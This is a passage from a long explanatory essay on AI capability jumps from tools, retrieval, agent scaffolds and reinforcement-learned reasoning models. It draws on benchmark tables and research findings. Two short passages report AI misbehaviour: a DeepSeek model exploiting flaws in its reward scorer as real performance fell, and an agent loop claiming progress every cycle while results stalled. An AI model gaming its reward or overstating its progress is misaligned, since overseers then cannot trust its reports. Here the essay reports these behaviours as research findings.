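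This was a large gain for GPT-J but did not improve on the field's best results. In Gao and colleagues' tests a few months earlier, Codex had scored 76.9% on ASDiv and 74.8% on SVAMP using written reasoning and no tools, although it had a few worked examples to follow and Toolformer had none.

When Schick and colleagues applied the method to smaller models, access to tools made almost no difference below about 775 million parameters, although the Wikipedia search helped somewhat. PAL had a similar threshold. Writing programs gave worse results than written reasoning with an early OpenAI model that was weak at coding, but better results with two later versions. A failed combination may therefore be worth trying again once one of its parts has improved.

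### The same model with and without tools

By 2026, developers routinely reported benchmark scores both with and without tools. One of the most common benchmarks is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions from the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors, presented in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the questions are designed so that a quick internet search won't answer them. The benchmark should therefore, if anything, understate the value of search.

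| Model | Without tools | With tools | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.1% | 40.8% | 21% |
| GLM-5 | 30.5% | 50.4% | 29% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.5% | 51.8% | 30% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 18% |

The top three rows come from Wizwand's *Reasoning & General on HLE*. The Mythos scores come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's published results. According to LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, the best score with tools had reached 70.0% by late October 2026.

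Tools added between 8 and 20 points. The strongest model in the table gained the least. Tools also removed a smaller share of its errors, so having less room to improve does not fully explain its smaller gain. It may have known more of the facts that weaker models had to look up. But one model is not enough to establish a trend, and the developers' test conditions differed.

"With tools" can also mean more than access to a search engine. Mythos Preview could search the web, open pages, run code and work through up to 3 million word fragments on a question, with its notes condensed every 50,000. Some of the 7.9-point gain may have come from being able to work on each question for longer. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had found it on such a site. Without similar precautions, a model's score with tools could be too high.

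Tools make a much larger difference on other tasks. On its own, Claude Fable 5 passed 29.8% of 100 tasks involving real PDF documents. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that an internal scaffold can raise this to 72.7% and Python tools to 87.6%. Testing only the plain model would have greatly underestimated what it could do with ordinary software.

Some tools become unnecessary as models improve, so combining a model with tools can provide an ability that a later model has by itself. Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models struggled with the video game *Pokémon FireRed* even with additional helper software, while Fable 5 finished it using little more than images of the screen.

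### Do long contexts replace retrieval?

RETRO could process 2,048 word fragments at a time. Some commercial models now accept about a million, so users can paste in whole books instead of searching for the right passages.

When the relevant documents fit in a model's context window, reading them in full often works better than retrieval. *RAGSmith* (2025) describes comparisons in which models that read the full source beat retrieval on some benchmarks, but at much greater cost. In *LongR* (2026), a model trained to find evidence in long texts outperformed both simple retrieval and a system that could search repeatedly. That comparison slightly favours long contexts because some models in the simple retrieval systems had extended reasoning switched off.

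*When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) concludes that long contexts work better than retrieval when evidence is spread evenly over many documents, and that retrieval works better when only a few passages matter, provided the search finds them. Even with a long context, somebody still has to find new documents about recent events.

A document collection can also be too large to fit in a model's context. The 21 million passages that Lewis and colleagues used contain about 2.1 billion words, more than 2,000 times what fits in a million-token context. The required computation grows quickly well before the text reaches that size. A million words is about 1,000 times as much text as ten retrieved passages, but self-attention has to make a million times as many comparisons.

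Long contexts have so far reduced the need for retrieval but not replaced it. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) still calls retrieval the dominant way of connecting language models to outside knowledge. Some systems now combine retrieval with long contexts, trying retrieval first and reading the full documents only for difficult questions.

### Short delays and early proposals

Publication dates give a rough idea of how long these combinations took.

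| System | Last main component | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| RAG, May 2020 | The DPR retriever, April 2020 | 1 month |
| WebGPT, December 2021 | Training on human preferences between texts, September 2020 | 15 months |
| PAL, November 2022 | Prompts for written reasoning, January 2022 | 10 months |
| Toolformer, February 2023 | Language models that generate training data, 2021 | about 2 years |

The choice of last component is debatable in every row. For example, REALM worked before DPR existed, so the DPR retriever was convenient but perhaps not essential. At least two of DPR's developers also worked on RAG, so they knew about DPR before the public did. Still, all four delays are two years or less, far shorter than the decades between the first game-playing neural networks and NNUE.

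The ideas for these combinations were often older than the components. *Giving BERT a Calculator* (2019), published three years before PAL, describes a language model that selected numbers from a text and an operation, such as addition or subtraction, for a program to carry out. In the meantime, other researchers connected calculators to much larger models with little success. On GSM8K, a calculator raised Codex's score by 2.3 points and that of Google's PaLM by 1.7. PaLM's developers also tried having it write Python, but it did worse than when it reasoned in words.

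A forecaster in mid-2022 could reasonably have concluded from those results that the combination had been tried and didn't work. PAL appeared within months, and another team posted a very similar method shortly afterwards. Gao and colleagues' tests with weaker models suggest that the main change was that models had become better at writing code. The style of the example programs also mattered. On some tasks, PAL did worse than written reasoning when the programs had no comments and used random letters as variable names.

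WebGPT also had a public forerunner, a system that Yuan and colleagues trained in 2019 to search and scroll through a supplied document. They suggested extending the idea to the whole web. Schick and colleagues reported that Toolformer could not pass one tool's output to another or revise a search after seeing the results.

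## Agents built by putting a language model in a software loop

An *agent*, unlike Toolformer, can react to what its tools return, because its scaffold calls the language model again after every action and includes the result in the input. All the parts for this loop were available by March 2023, when a program called AutoGPT made agents famous. AutoGPT could do very little, and agents took another year or two to become useful.

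### How the loop works

The most common design is ReAct, which researchers introduced in 2022.

1. The scaffold sends the model an instruction, a list of available commands and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes a short note about what to do next, followed by a command.
3. The scaffold runs the command, for instance by opening a file or starting a program.
4. The scaffold adds the output, called an *observation*, to the record.
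5. The scaffold calls the model again with the longer record. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or the budget runs out.

The model's parameters stay the same throughout, so it can use only those earlier results that appear in its input.

Developers have added several parts to this loop. A memory stores notes outside the model's input, because a long record eventually exceeds what the model can read. Some scaffolds have the model write a plan before it acts, and most return an error message after a failed command so the model can retry.

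Several copies of a model can also cooperate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, built a scaffold called Triframe and describes it in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). Before every action, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold then runs only the highest-rated action.

### Fixing one bug

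*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that fixes bugs in real Python projects. In one case, it edited a 3,093-line file that classifies equations to be solved in whole numbers. For one type of equation, the code checked the coefficients but not whether all the powers were the same. The steps below show where that edit fits in the usual order of a SWE-agent run.

1. The agent reads the bug report, writes a short program that should trigger the bug, and runs it to confirm the wrong result.
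2. It searches the project for words from the report and opens the file. The scaffold shows up to 100 numbered lines at a time.
3. It notes that a check on the powers is missing and replaces lines 404 to 407 with a version that includes one.
4. The scaffold checks the new code for syntax errors. If there are any, it discards the edit, shows the error and asks for another attempt. Otherwise it shows the updated file.
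5. The agent runs its short program again. If the result is still wrong, it makes another edit, and if the result is right, it submits the fix.

Successful runs took a median of 12 steps and cost $1.21.

### AutoGPT had the parts but rarely worked

Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a video game company, released AutoGPT on March 30, 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Users typed in a goal, and the program split it into subtasks and worked through them by itself. The project's page, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, lists web search, short-term and long-term memory, file storage and plugins. It also warns that the program may do badly in complex business settings and includes a request for users to share their results if it does well.

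AutoGPT soon topped GitHub's list of trending projects. A reviewer for Tom's Hardware tried it and a similar agent, BabyAGI, that April and could not find any practical task that either did well.

*GAIA* (November 2023) is a benchmark of 466 questions that are simple for people but require steps such as browsing the web or reading a spreadsheet. Level 1 questions take up to about five steps, level 2 questions take five to ten, and level 3 questions can take any number.

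| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with tools chosen by a person | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |

Across all three levels, AutoGPT answered about 22 questions correctly and GPT-4 alone answered about 20, so the loop, memory and tools barely improved the score. AutoGPT took almost eight minutes per level 1 question, compared with 11 seconds for GPT-4.

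GPT-4 answered about 68 questions when a person picked the tools, so the model could benefit from tools, and much of AutoGPT's difficulty was probably in directing itself. AutoGPT's prompts and settings may also have been poor. Nobody can exactly reproduce the results with hand-picked tools, because the available plugins kept changing.

One reason for the failure is that errors accumulate over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it will complete a 50-step task only 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds 61% of the time. A modest improvement in the model can therefore make a useless agent useful with no change to the loop.

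Real agents can recover from mistakes, but mistakes make later success less likely. SWE-agent had a 90.5% chance of eventually making a valid edit when it started one, but a 57.2% chance after one failed attempt. Part of the drop is presumably because difficult edits fail more often. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) reports that success rates on several agent benchmarks fell steeply as tasks became longer.

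Agents also got stuck repeating themselves. The testers in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) ended a run if the agent kept issuing nearly identical commands. Limited input length probably contributed, since an agent may repeat a command when the record of its earlier attempts no longer fits in the input. Most AutoGPT users had a version of GPT-4 that could process about 8,000 word fragments at a time, which Yang and colleagues later considered too few for their agent.

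AutoGPT also had to judge its own progress. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the agent fixed and varied what its evaluator could see. The agent reported an improvement in every cycle. Evaluators that read only the agent's transcript accepted many cycles in which real results had stalled or worsened. The agent achieved more when the evaluator checked the results independently. This suggests that although AutoGPT's feature list looked complete, it was missing a component that reliably checked its work.

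### A better interface for the same model

Software is a convenient field for agents because a program can test the result. Yang and colleagues used SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects, in which a problem counts as solved only if the changed code passes the tests. They compared three ways of using GPT-4 Turbo on a subset of 300 problems.

| Method | Solved | Average cost |
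|---|---|---|
| Retrieve relevant files and write one answer | 2.7% | $0.13 |
| Loop with an ordinary command line | 11.0% | $1.46 |
| Loop with SWE-agent's interface | 18.0% | $1.67 |

The loop added about eight percentage points, and the better interface added another seven. On the full benchmark, SWE-agent solved 12.5%, compared with 3.8% for the best system without a loop. SWE-agent used the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, so if that model was the last component to become available, the combination followed about six months later.

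Yang and colleagues also report that the interface has a 10.7-point advantage over the command line. That figure compares SWE-agent, which had seen a worked example, with a command-line agent that had not. The difference is 7 points when both agents have an example and 9 points when neither does.

SWE-agent's interface has short search commands, a viewer that shows part of the open file, and a single command that replaces a range of lines. The ablations changed one feature at a time.

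| Version | Solved |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| No worked example | 16.3% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% |
| Full record of old outputs | 15.0% |
| 30 lines of the file shown, not 100 | 14.3% |
| Whole file shown | 12.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| No special edit command | 10.3% |

The agent did worse with a search tool that showed results one at a time, as many programs for people do, than with no search commands. It looked through every result and used up its budget.

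Differences of two or three points amount to only six to nine problems and could be partly chance. The losses also overlap. Removing the edit command lowered the score by 7.7 points and removing the search commands lowered it by 2.3, a total of 10 points, but the whole interface added only 7.

A better interface could not prevent every failure. In about half the failures, the model's fix was wrong or too narrow, which mostly reflects its programming ability. Another 23% involved a series of failed edits.

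### How much the scaffold contributes

Researchers separate the contributions of the model and the scaffold by holding one fixed and changing the other. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, collects results of both kinds on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. With the scaffold fixed, the score rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with the later Claude Opus 4. With the model fixed as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. This 20-point range is almost as large as the 24.2-point gain from changing the model.

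The size of the effect varies widely across other comparisons. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a project that runs many models in more than one scaffold, has found both very large and very small differences. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites the largest of these differences, and the GPT-4.1 scores below come directly from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds.

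| Model | Task | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Software | 34% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | Software | 12% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GAIA, level 2 | 56% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | GAIA | 49.7% | 50.3% |

The large software differences come from comparing SWE-agent with a general-purpose scaffold in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. In a 2026 analysis of the leaderboard's data, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than models did. In some cases, a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. But most of these comparisons also use the general-purpose scaffold as the baseline, and the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks.

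Well-designed scaffolds differ much less from each other. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports tests of three recent models in three coding scaffolds on 642 tasks. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The scaffold had more effect on cost, and one model used twice as many tokens (word fragments) per solved task in one scaffold as in another. *BankerToolBench* (2026) likewise found that the scaffold had a modest effect on the quality of investment-banking work and a large effect on running time.

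METR compared its own simple scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, with Claude Code and Codex, the commercial coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. It measured each agent's *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR then resampled the results many times. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the model, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. People usually supervise the commercial agents, but METR's tasks involve no human user, so the test may understate the agents' value in ordinary work.

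These results suggest that a bad scaffold can hide most of a model's ability, while a very elaborate scaffold adds little over a decent one. The choice of scaffold can also change how models rank. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) compared model rankings across scaffolds and found that agreement ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Do models absorb scaffolds?

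Many developers expect scaffolds to matter less over time because companies train models to do what the software used to do. Results from models given only an ordinary command line are good evidence for this. In 2024, restricting GPT-4 Turbo to a command line lowered its score from 18% to 11%. Later, mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that also offers only a command line, solved 76.8% of SWE-bench Verified with Claude Opus 4.5. According to the survey, a much fuller scaffold reached 77.6% with a model of the same family.

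The survey's other figures fit this pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 30% fewer errors in the best scaffold than in the worst, but Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 made only 16% fewer. The smaller difference for the Opus models is therefore not just a result of scores approaching 100%.

Training can also add more than scaffolding does. METR (2024) found that OpenAI's training of GPT-4 after its initial training on text raised agents' success by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own work on prompts, tools and extra attempts added less.

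The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute uses the SWE-bench benchmark to compare the strongest model in a basic scaffold with the strongest agent anyone had built at the time. The advantage of the better scaffolds peaked in late 2024, when they raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap has since shown signs of narrowing. The institute cautions that this may be because the benchmark leaves little room for higher scores, or because scaffold developers have not caught up with the newest models.

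Starace's experiment is the strongest evidence against absorption. Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models. On the easier GAIA questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds shrank from 25 points for Anthropic's weakest model to 13 for the middle one and 3 for the strongest. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest model depended most on its scaffold.

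However, the 28-point gap may come as much from the tools as from the loop. The weakest scaffold had no text editor, and it had a web browser instead of the search tool the other two had. Those two had identical tools and helped Claude Opus 4.7 by almost the same amount, although one used three cooperating roles and the other just wrote a plan first. The figure also leaves out runs spoiled by a fault in Anthropic's service, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which may serve some of the same purpose as a planning scaffold.

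Absorbing a technique into a model through training can also make the model work better in one particular scaffold than in others. In *AgencyBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 20.5% higher in Anthropic's own scaffold than in a general one, possibly because Anthropic had trained it to use that scaffold's commands. The test covered only ten scenarios, and METR found no such advantage for the same model.

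The most likely explanation is that models learn the techniques needed for tasks of a given difficulty, such as how to edit a file reliably, while harder tasks create new uses for scaffolds. A model also still needs a scaffold to access today's web pages or a company's files. Gundlach and colleagues consider that future models might build their own tools as needed, but they expect scaffolds to be at least as important as they are now.

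### Teams of agents

Adding more copies of a model does not reliably help. One of Starace's scaffolds had a planner, an actor that carried out subtasks, and a rater that reviewed the progress. On the harder questions, it beat a single ReAct agent by 19 to 28 points with Anthropic's three models, though the same difference in tools applies to this comparison. The gains were about 6 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 2 points with GPT-5.5, both too small to distinguish from chance.

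The three-role team is more fairly compared with the scaffold that had the same tools but only wrote a plan and then followed it. With Gemini, this simpler scaffold answered 86% of the harder questions at $0.23 per correct answer, while the team answered 75% at $0.41. METR's early measurements were also mixed. GPT-5 did better in Triframe's group of advisers and raters, while Claude Opus 4.5 did better alone.

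Another approach is to run many copies of an agent separately and keep the best result. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr recalls that scores on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, kept rising as agents made more attempts, although observers had expected them to level off quickly. Agents also tend to stop early. On a task with a ten-hour limit, several models stopped after two to four hours on average. Benchmark scores may therefore understate what a large group of agents could do with more time, at least on tasks where a program can identify the best attempt.

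None of these experiments tests hundreds of agents that divide up a large project. Such a team could do more work in parallel, but it could also spread one agent's mistake to all the others.

### Dating useful agents

By March 2023, AutoGPT had combined a capable model, a loop, memory and tools, so a forecaster who checked only for those components would have dated useful agents to that month. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the best models in late 2023 completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that take an expert at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. The forecast would therefore have been one to two years too early, depending on what counts as useful.

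The missing information was the model's reliability, which time horizons measure better than a list of parts does. AI Engineer's summary of a 2025 talk by METR's Joel Becker gives horizons of about 4 minutes for Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, and 15 minutes for o1-preview, released that September. Those two points imply that the horizon doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, it would have reached 2 hours and 42 minutes, METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, around August 2025. OpenAI released that model in November 2025, so the projection would have been about three months early.

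This projection is partly hindsight, since METR did not publish the trend until 2025. Nobody could have made it when AutoGPT appeared, because there was no series of measurements to extend. Two points are also very little data, and the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is uncertain, ranging from 75 to 350 minutes. That range is equivalent to seven months of progress at the projected rate.

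## Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning on written reasoning

OpenAI's o1-preview had a time horizon almost four times that of Claude 3 Opus. It was a *reasoning model*, a new kind of language model that learns through reinforcement learning to write out a long solution before it answers. OpenAI announced the first one, o1, in September 2024. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained a similar model, DeepSeek-R1. Most of the components were at least two years old by then.

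| Component | Date |
|---|---|
| Policy-gradient reinforcement learning | 1992 |
| Large sets of math problems with known answers | 2021 |
| Step-by-step prompting | 2022 |
| Training on a model's own correct solutions (STaR) | 2022 |
| A strong enough pretrained model | probably 2024 |

Policy-gradient methods are the kind of reinforcement learning that reasoning models use. Each action is the choice of the next token.

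*Chain-of-thought prompting* gets a model to write intermediate steps, either by showing it worked examples or by adding a sentence such as "Let's think step by step". Writing these steps more than tripled Codex's score on school math problems.

STaR, by Zelikman and colleagues, had already combined several of these parts. In STaR, a model writes out solutions, a program discards those with wrong final answers, and the model trains on the rest. Reinforcement learning also uses the wrong solutions, by making the model less likely to produce them. In tests on a small model, *DeepSeekMath* (2024) found that this worked better than training only on correct solutions. That advantage may not hold generally, because *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites later work in which simpler methods similar to STaR were competitive with reinforcement learning.

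### One update with four answers

The training repeats a short loop.

1. The model writes several solutions to a problem with a known answer.
2. A verifier compares each final answer with the known one. For programming problems, it runs the code against tests.
3. Correct solutions receive a reward of 1 and wrong ones a reward of 0.
4. The training program adjusts the parameters so that solutions with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.
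5. The updated model writes solutions to the next problems.

An older method for step 4, called PPO, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict how much reward to expect. DeepSeek's rule, *group relative policy optimization*, uses the average reward of the group instead. It gives each solution an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

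Suppose the model writes four solutions and only the first is correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The probability ratios in the table are invented.

| Solution | Reward | Advantage | New probability ÷ old | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.73 | 1.10 | 1.91 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.95 | −0.55 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.95 | −0.55 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.95 | −0.55 |

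The update adjusts the model to raise the average of the last column. Before the update, all the ratios are 1 and the average is zero. Making the correct solution 10% more likely and each wrong one 5% less likely raises the average to about 0.065. To keep the steps small, the rule gives no extra credit once a ratio leaves a set range, and it subtracts a penalty if the model moves too far from an earlier copy of itself.

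If all four solutions are wrong, or all four are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model therefore has to solve a problem occasionally before it can learn to solve it reliably. DeepSeek used 16 solutions per problem. A model with a 10% success rate has an 81% chance of at least one correct solution in 16, but a model with a 0.1% success rate has only a 1.6% chance.

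### Contest scores before and after

The usual test was the AIME, a difficult contest for American high school students. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives the 2024 scores for GPT-4o and o1, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the rest. All are averages for a single attempt.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, start of training | 15.6% | not reported |
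| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, end of training | 77.9% | not reported |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.2% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 75% |

The 2025 contest took place after DeepSeek had trained R1, so memorised answers can't explain the high scores. (The 2025 figure for o1 is for a version from December 2024.)

OpenAI didn't name the model that o1 started from in its announcement, so GPT-4o is only the likely starting point. R1-Zero allows a cleaner before-and-after comparison because DeepSeek made it by applying only reinforcement learning to its *base model*, which had been pretrained but not trained further. R1 started from the same base model but also learned from example solutions, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

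R1-Zero's gain of 62 points somewhat overstates what reinforcement learning added. DeepSeek-V3, which had the same base and more conventional further training, scored 39.2%, about 39 points below R1-Zero. But DeepSeek-V3 had also learned from the output of an earlier reasoning model, according to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, so the gain over purely conventional training is probably between 39 and 62 points.

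More attempts would not have given GPT-4o the same ability. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised its 2024 score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. On a larger set of contest problems, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711. Taking the most common of 16 GPT-4o answers barely helped, even though those answers together were longer than R1's single answer.

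This was a capability jump. Excluding V3, the best score in DeepSeek's comparison by a model without reasoning training was 16.0%, from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o had scored 9.3% in May, so scores were rising by about 15 points a year. At that rate, they would have reached o1's level around four years later than o1 did. Two models from different companies are weak evidence of a trend, but a broader measure also shows faster progress. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models gained about 8 points a year on its index of many benchmarks before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards.

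### DeepSeek's failed combinations

DeepSeek also tried to combine a language model with Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo had combined with neural networks to play Go. The language model divided its answers into steps, and a value network guided the search through possible continuations. DeepSeek then trained both networks on the resulting solutions.

DeepSeek found that tree search helped a trained model find answers, but repeated rounds of search and training did not keep improving the model. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand from each point. With that limit, the model sometimes got stuck on mediocre solutions. DeepSeek also struggled to train a value network to judge unfinished reasoning.

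Rewarding individual steps didn't work well either. Steps were hard to define and to check, and the model learned to exploit errors in the network that scored them. A similar problem arose when DeepSeek used a learned judge of helpfulness. The reward kept rising while the model's performance in programming contests fell. A reliable verifier was therefore an essential component.

DeepSeek's reported failures are useful examples of results that usually go unpublished, but they don't provide a hit rate because DeepSeek did not list everything it tried. DeepSeek also cautions that these failures don't prove the approaches can't work.

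### Does the training create new ability?

*DeepSeekMath* reported that reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of the model's majority votes but not its *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The paper suggested that training had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, rather than teaching it to solve new ones.

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

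pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A success rate of 2% thus gives a pass@256 of 99.4%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base and trained models on several mathematics benchmarks. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

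Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read each model's correct answers to the hardest problems it had solved on GSM8K, the benchmark of school math problems. The base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

Training can raise a model's single-attempt accuracy while lowering its pass@256, the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and the trained model solves the first 90% of the time but never solves the second. Average single-attempt accuracy rises from 10% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

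Other experiments also suggest that much of the ability was already there.

- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts.
- *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a better way of choosing a base model's output, which matched the single-attempt results of reinforcement learning without any training.
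- *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed a model's output but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* adds that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can beat training on millions of worked examples. So few problems seem unlikely to teach that much mathematics from scratch.

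Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that a lower pass@256 doesn't prove that a model learned nothing new. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, the estimated pass@256 is almost 100%. Further training on that problem can hardly raise it, but does make the model's solutions less varied. In their experiment, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training problems raised single-attempt accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

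When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Even ordinary training led to solutions for some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, although more problems changed from solved to unsolved. The base model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems, since a model with a 0.2% success rate has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

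Artificial tasks give researchers more control over what a model already knows. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught a model two functions, f and g, but withheld the combination f(g(x)). The model then learned the combination through reinforcement learning. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning enabled a model to solve chains of three to five subproblems if its earlier training had included chains of two, but otherwise brought no improvement.

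Qu's own experiments suggest an explanation. Small models that had learned every individual step still failed to improve if they never produced a complete solution during training. Once they were given a modest number of worked examples combining the steps, reinforcement learning produced large gains.

The two explanations also overlap. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models gain new abilities by becoming better at simple steps. For example, a model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. At 95% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time. In practice, the model has gained the ability to solve the problem by improving at steps it could already do some of the time.

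Short training on familiar problems seems mainly to bring out existing ability, while longer or better-targeted training can add new ability. Either way, the gain in single-attempt accuracy is a real capability jump, because a user who can't check 256 answers gets little benefit from one of them being right.

### How much training compute the gain was worth

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated how much more compute ordinary training would have needed to match reasoning models. It fitted a curve to the training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's models, then used the curve to estimate the compute corresponding to o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, o1's gain over GPT-4o was equivalent to about a 9× increase in training compute. Across benchmarks and models, the estimates ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of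 about 10×. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute.

Training and longer answers contributed about equally, judging by versions of Claude with and without extended reasoning. For a total gain of 10×, each would contribute roughly 3×.

These rough estimates assume that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and they don't separate reasoning training from other improvements in algorithms. Epoch AI suggests that the gain on these benchmarks was plausibly larger than the transformer's. Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's gain at 352× at 2023 scale, but they measured text prediction rather than benchmark scores, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable.

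Adding reasoning training to a smaller pretraining run could save a lot of money. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives an example in which $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of reasoning training produce a model that matches one with $200 million of pretraining. DeepSeek puts the cost of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at $202,000, excluding the base model.

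The gain also varied by task. About 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and tests of fiction writing and of guessing where a photograph was taken showed little. o1 also scored only modestly on the ARC-AGI benchmark, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results*. Mathematics and programming probably benefited most because a program can check the answers.

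### Why it worked in 2024 and not in 2022

Earlier base models were most likely too weak for this training to work. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which became repetitive as their answers grew longer and did not improve meaningfully on the AIME. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve.

A model's size may matter less than how often it can already solve the problems. DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. It reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally trained version. Qwen2-Math-7B came out in August 2024, before o1, so it could not have learned its reasoning from o1's answers on the web.

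Limits on solution length were another obstacle. *DeepSeekMath* limited solutions to 1,024 tokens, and reinforcement learning raised the model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, only from 46.8% to 51.7%. R1-Zero could write up to 32,768 tokens, and its accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled that limit late in training. Even an average R1 solution would not have fitted in the 8,000-token version of GPT-4 that most AutoGPT users had in 2023.

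DeepSeek's new update rule was probably less important. It saved memory, but Yue and colleagues found that six reinforcement learning algorithms performed similarly. None of these experiments applied the 2024 method to a model from 2022, so the relative importance of each factor is uncertain.

The delay was about two years if the last component was STaR, but only months if it was a strong enough base model. GPT-4o came out four months before o1, and DeepSeek released V3 one month before R1.

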